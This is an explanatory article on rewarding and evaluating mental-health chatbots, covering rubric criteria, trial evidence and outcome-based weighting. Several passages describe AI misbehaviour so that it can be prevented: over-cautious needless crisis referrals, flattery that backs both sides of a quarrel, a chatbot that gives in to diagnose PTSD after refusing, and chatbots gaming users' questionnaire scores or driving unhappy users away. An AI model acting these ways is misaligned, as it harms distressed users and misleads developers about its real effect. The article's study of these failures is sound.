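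Developers who worry about these problems may reward caution instead, but a model can over-optimise for that too. It may answer almost any sad message with a short expression of concern and a helpline number, because that reply looks safest. Jafari's team warned that this could be worst for people who can't afford a professional.

None of *SAFE-Teen*'s 22 criteria is mainly about coldness or needless referral, so a model trained only to pass them might learn to send people elsewhere at the first sign of trouble. The clinicians found it hard to balance asking about risk against raising concerns that the teenager didn't have. A score for accuracy alone could also encourage coldness, since the cold models in Ibrahim's experiment made fewer mistakes than the warm ones.

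A small error rate can produce many needless referrals. Suppose ChatGPT sent a crisis number to the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and to 5% of everybody else by mistake. About 33 people would get an unnecessary referral for each person who showed those signs. Adding a phone number to a helpful reply does little harm, but sending the number in place of a reply could put someone off asking again.

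Another *SAFE-Teen* transcript includes both kinds of failure. A simulated 16-year-old with nightmares about a violent aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was PTSD. The chatbot declined to diagnose and mentioned another therapist or a confidential service. The teenager replied that this felt like being sent away. After several more requests, the chatbot said PTSD was likely. It would have been better to keep talking about the nightmares without pressing the referral or offering a diagnosis.

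### Spotting the failures and preventing them

Each failure leaves signs that a developer can look for, though a rising training score will hide most of them.

| Failure | Sign | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The chatbot backs both people when each gives their side of the same quarrel | Score fairness separately from warmth |
| Lost accuracy | It makes more mistakes when a sad remark accompanies the same question | Give no credit for warmth if a fact is wrong |
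| Dependence | It stops mentioning other people once the user has refused their help | Leave return visits and chat length out of the reward |
| Short-lived relief | The user brings back the same worry night after night | Score a series of conversations together |
| Stock phrases | Replies to unrelated messages open in the same way | Penalise repetition, except in safety messages |
| Too much caution | Ordinary sadness prompts a crisis number | Include harmless messages in tests and count needless referrals as failures |

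Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though they don't know whether this would preserve both. Adding the two scores may not be enough, because a high warmth score could offset a factual error. In the table, a reply therefore earns no credit for warmth if it gets a fact wrong.

Developers also need held-out raters, whose scores are never used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out scores fall, the model has probably started getting worse. But held-out raters with the same tastes as the training raters would miss the problem. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, presumably for some of the same reasons that users give a thumbs-up, while expert testers had different standards and sensed that something was wrong. A second LLM judge is a weak substitute for held-out raters, because LLM judges often share a tendency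 to overrate AI replies.

Scoring the whole conversation catches models that refuse at first and give in later. *SAFE-Teen*'s judge reads the full transcript and records the worst rating on each criterion, so a good opening can't compensate for a later failure. The judge must also identify the messages its verdict is based on. A developer could then lower the reward for the reply that went wrong without penalising the sound ones before it.

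These checks don't matter if developers can set them aside whenever the scores are good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat flattery and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good and the only warning comes from testers' impressions.

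## Could users' measured improvement replace expert judgement as the reward?

Users' measured improvement could help a developer choose between versions of a chatbot, but it comes too late and depends on too many other things to score single replies. It is still an attractive target because it would avoid many of the disagreements among experts. If reply R helped people more than reply Q, it wouldn't matter which school of therapy preferred Q. Many therapists already track improvement as they work, and several trials have measured it in people who use chatbots.

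### How therapists use progress scores

In progress feedback, clients regularly fill in a short questionnaire, often at every session, and the therapist sees the result. A common choice is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks and a total score from 0 to 27. De Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* that more advanced systems compare each score with how earlier clients progressed. Suppose a client starts at 16 and similar clients usually score between 9 and 15 by the fourth session. If this client scores 18, the software warns the therapist that treatment is not on track. Therapists need the warning because they rarely foresee deterioration, as Hannan's study of 550 clients showed.

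Giving therapists feedback has a small but fairly consistent benefit. The largest meta-analysis, with 58 studies and 21,699 people, found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall (95% range 0.10 to 0.20) and by 0.17 among clients who were not on track. Feedback also reduced dropout, by an amount equivalent to a fall from about 23% of clients to 20%. Other meta-analyses put the overall effect on symptoms anywhere from 0.07 to 0.40. An early one, described in *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, found an effect of 0.10 that was no longer detectable at follow-up.

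Therapists also need to know how to respond to a warning. Effect sizes for clients who were not on track reached 0.35 to 0.49 when the system also helped therapists find the problem, for example with questions about the therapeutic alliance or the client's motivation. In some recent studies, warnings alone did not help and may have demoralised people. In one trial, a third of clinicians never opened a report.

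A chatbot could use progress scores in the same way without being trained on them. It could ask people every week or two how they are doing, and change its approach or suggest a professional if they are getting worse. Using the scores as a reward is riskier. A therapist who sees a bad score can find out that the client has just lost a job, whereas a training algorithm would make the preceding replies less likely for everyone.

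### Predicting improvement early

A developer who doesn't want to wait months to measure improvement could reward predicted improvement instead. *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) used records from 45,876 people who took an online course with help from a human supporter. Its neural network predicted whether each person's symptoms would fall by more than measurement error could explain. After three rounds of questionnaires, about five weeks into the course, the predictions were right more than 87% of the time.

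By comparison, predicting that no one would improve reliably on the depression measure would have been right about 74% of the time, because only about 26% of people did. When people left early, the team also treated their last score as their final one, and tested predictions that used data up to and including that last questionnaire. In some cases, the network's input therefore probably included the score that determined the outcome it was predicting.

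The network reached this accuracy using only past symptom scores. It can predict who is likely to recover, partly because some people have already begun to, but it can't identify which message helped them. A developer could reward a week of conversation whenever the predicted chance of recovery rose during that week. This would shorten the wait, but the rise could have come from any of dozens of replies or from something else that happened to the person.

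### What the chatbot trials found

The best-known trial tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College designed to treat mental health problems. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the trial as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The team randomly assigned 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

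Dartmouth's headline result is a 51% average fall in depression symptoms. The table shows the changes in PHQ-9 scores reported in National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

| Time since start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

A difference of more than 3 points is substantial. But people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot's users over the eight weeks, so the 51% greatly overstates what the chatbot added. Therabot's users also improved more than people on the waiting list on anxiety ($d = 0.84$ at four weeks and 0.79 at eight) and on concerns about weight (0.82 and 0.63).

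Users rated their alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average, which the researchers consider comparable to ratings of human therapists. But such scores may not distinguish good helpers from mediocre ones. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) reported in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* that Wysa, an earlier chatbot, scored 3.64 within five days of installation. In one of the trials that Wehmann and colleagues reviewed, people rated a self-help program about as highly overall as therapy by email.

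Staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from the Dartmouth centre behind the trial, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

A waiting-list group shows how people change over time without the treatment, but they know they aren't getting it yet. They may feel disappointed, or delay seeking other help because treatment is coming. Therabot's users also received daily attention and a reason to hope. The trial therefore can't show whether a mood diary or an ordinary chatbot would have worked as well, or whether one kind of reply helped more than another.

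In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to what a developer needs. They assigned 147 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy (which looks for small, practical steps), to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires only. After three weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire-only group, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations. The two chatbots differed by only 0.03. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression questionnaire.

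The therapy chatbot's special design may still have helped. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the 0.03 difference has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4. Also, 39% of the people using the therapy chatbot completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of those using ChatGPT.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which assigned 977 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The table shows the students' average anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21.

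| Group | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai's advantage on anxiety at 12 weeks was about 2.1 points, but more than half of it arose because the other groups became more anxious. Something in the students' lives may have been making them more anxious, and Kai may have protected its users from it. Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so it was a weak standard for comparison. On depression, Kai's advantage was 1.9 points over the waiting list, but its 0.65-point advantage over group therapy missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

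Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes an earlier report by the same team, which compared the same three groups among 995 students. The samples may overlap, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more, but alliance was linked to improvement only indirectly.

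More use doesn't always bring more improvement. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues divided 1,187 Japanese adults into three groups. Two groups took the same online CBT course, one with empathic and advisory messages from an older, non-generative AI and one without, while the third group waited. By week six, a little over 40% of the group with AI messages were still doing the exercises, compared with about 30% of the group without them. Yet the two groups' average PHQ-9 scores were almost identical at week seven (7.90 with the messages and 7.75 without). A reward based on continued use would have favoured the AI messages, although they produced no measurable benefit.

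So and colleagues also found that people who received an empathic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of keeping up the exercises. But people had to do an exercise to receive a message, so the figure may mainly reflect the difference between those who started the course and those who didn't.

Two meta-analyses from 2026 leave the average effect of chatbots uncertain. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit of 0.40 for depression across ten studies, but almost none for anxiety (0.03, eight studies). *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and estimated a benefit of 0.46 for depression, with a 95% range from a benefit of 1.02 to a harm of 0.10. The predicted effect in a new setting ranges from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. The paper also reports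 a p-value of .01, which doesn't fit the 95% range.

### How many people a comparison needs

Two versions of a decent chatbot will probably differ much less than a chatbot and a waiting list. The number of people needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference between the versions. The value 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table's last column allows for 36% of people not answering the final questionnaire, as in Shoshani's follow-up.

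| True difference ($d$) | People needed per version | People to enrol per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 610 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,440 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 9,750 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the required sample. Samples must be large because people's lives vary so much. Some people will find a job or a new partner during the study, others will fall ill, and many will have started using the chatbot in an unusually bad week. Random assignment evens out such differences only in a large sample. Adjusting for starting scores cuts the required sample by 36% if starting and final scores correlate at 0.6.

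The developer of a popular chatbot could recruit a few thousand volunteers to compare two versions, but scoring single replies this way would be impractical. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages. If each message got one reply, and all the replies contributed equally to the 3.5-point advantage at four weeks, each reply contributed about 0.013 points. By the formula above, a trial would need about 3.2 million people per group to detect the effect of one such reply.

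A developer could instead give every reply in a successful course the same credit and let the errors average out. But with hundreds of replies per course, the algorithm would need an enormous number of courses to tell good replies from bad ones.

### Rewarding the people who stay

Missing answers can also make a worse chatbot look better. In an invented example, two versions of a chatbot have 100 users each. Half of each group improve by 6 points and half don't improve at all, so the true average is 3 points for both versions. Version B annoys the users it isn't helping, and most of them leave without answering the final questionnaire.

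| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Improved users who answer | 50 | 50 |
| Unimproved users who answer | 50 | 10 |
| Average improvement reported | 3 points | 5 points |

A reward based on reported improvement would favour version B and teach the chatbot to drive unhappy users away. Counting everyone who leaves as unimproved would remove that incentive, but it would penalise a chatbot whose users leave because they feel better. A better approach would be to ask people who leave whether they improved, and to report how many never answer.

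### What a symptom score leaves out

Even complete questionnaires measure only part of what people want from help. De Jong and colleagues cite research in which patients preferred measures of positive change, such as wellbeing and quality of life. They also describe a young client who found a symptom questionnaire useful but wished it covered gender dysphoria. A psychodynamic therapist may want clients to understand themselves better, and a person-centred therapist may want them to trust their own judgement, neither of which the PHQ-9 measures.

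The choice of measure can affect which replies are rewarded. For the person whose partner left on Sunday, rewarding lower depression scores might favour replies that distract them from the loss, even if they would rather grieve. Asking people to name a goal at the start and rate their progress later would capture some of what a standard questionnaire misses. But some people may choose goals that a clinician would question, such as winning the partner back by any means.

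A chatbot could also learn to improve users' questionnaire answers without improving their condition. It might remind users how far they have come just before they answer, or make them reluctant to disappoint it. De Jong and colleagues warn of a similar bias in feedback studies, where the questionnaire the therapist sees is often also the main measure of success. Researchers could reduce this risk by collecting the answers outside the chat and using a different measure for the final test.

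### Experimenting on people in distress

Linking replies to outcomes requires more sensitive data than predicting outcomes does. Prasad's team removed everything people had typed, along with demographic details and exact dates. A developer who wants to know which replies help must keep the conversation and connect it to later symptom scores. Even without names, a conversation can identify someone through details such as an account of a breakup.

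Consent is also harder to obtain. The people in Prasad's data had agreed to let researchers analyse their anonymous records. Letting a chatbot try different replies on you is a bigger commitment, and someone who opens the app in a panic at night is poorly placed to consider it carefully. Kuta and colleagues sensibly excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress, but the trial therefore provides little evidence of how the chatbots would affect those people.

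Developers already change how chatbots respond to distressed people, usually without finding out who gets better. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, reached users without a trial of whether it helped them. A study with informed consent could be more careful than ordinary product development if people can refuse without losing access and every version meets the same safety requirements. An independent group should be able to stop the study if one version seems to be causing harm.

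### Using outcomes to correct the rubric

A more practical approach is to keep training on a rubric and use outcomes to check whether its criteria deserve their weights. The developer would first turn a few uncertain criteria into differences between versions of the chatbot. For the rubric proposed earlier, three could be:

- asking what the person wants from the conversation, or leaving this to them
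- explaining the reason for each suggestion, or just making it
- offering a suitable technique in most conversations, or mainly reflecting feelings

Combining these choices gives eight versions in a factorial design, so every participant helps to test all three choices. Detecting an effect of 0.1 for each choice takes about 3,140 people with complete data, or roughly 4,900 at the start if 36% are lost. A stricter threshold to allow for testing three choices at once would add about a third. Testing whether two choices reinforce each other would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

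The participants would be adults with at least mild symptoms, since people who score near zero have little room to improve. Anyone in immediate danger would receive the usual crisis response and would not enter the experiment. The table lists what the researchers would measure.

| Measure | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (main outcome) | Start, 4 weeks, 3 months | Whether depression improves |
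| Wellbeing and progress towards the person's own goal | Same times | Benefits that a symptom score misses |
| Time spent with other people | Same times | A warning sign of dependence |
| Ratings of the chatbot, including the alliance | After some conversations | What users like |
| Blind ratings by clinicians from several schools | A sample of conversations | What experts approve of |
| Rubric scores from an LLM judge | All conversations | Whether the versions really differed as planned |

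The researchers could use these measures to check whether the versions that experts approve of, or that users like, also help the most.

The developer would then adjust the weights, but not rely entirely on one trial. A standard method averages the effect expected beforehand, $b_0$, with the effect found in the trial, $\hat b$, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{b_0/\tau^2 + \hat b/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}$$

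Here $\tau$ is the uncertainty in the developer's expectation and $s$ is the trial's standard error, about 0.036 with 1,570 people in each group. Suppose the developer expected each criterion to improve outcomes by 0.05, give or take 0.05. The next table shows how invented trial results would change the weights of three criteria that began equal, assuming the versions changed how often replies met each criterion by the same amount.

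| Criterion | Effect in trial | Updated estimate | New share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the person wants | 0.12 | 0.096 | 67% |
| Explains suggestions | 0.04 | 0.043 | 30% |
| Offers a technique | −0.02 | 0.004 | 3% |

The safety requirements would stay separate from this calculation, because serious harm is too rare for such a trial to measure reliably, and nobody should withhold a crisis response to find out whether it works.

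After retraining the chatbot with the new weights, the developer would need to compare it with the old version in a second trial with new participants. The first trial tests each criterion over a limited range, and strong training could push the chatbot well beyond that range. If the retrained chatbot earned higher rubric scores but its users did no better than the old version's users, the developer should keep the old version and find out what the new one had learned to do.
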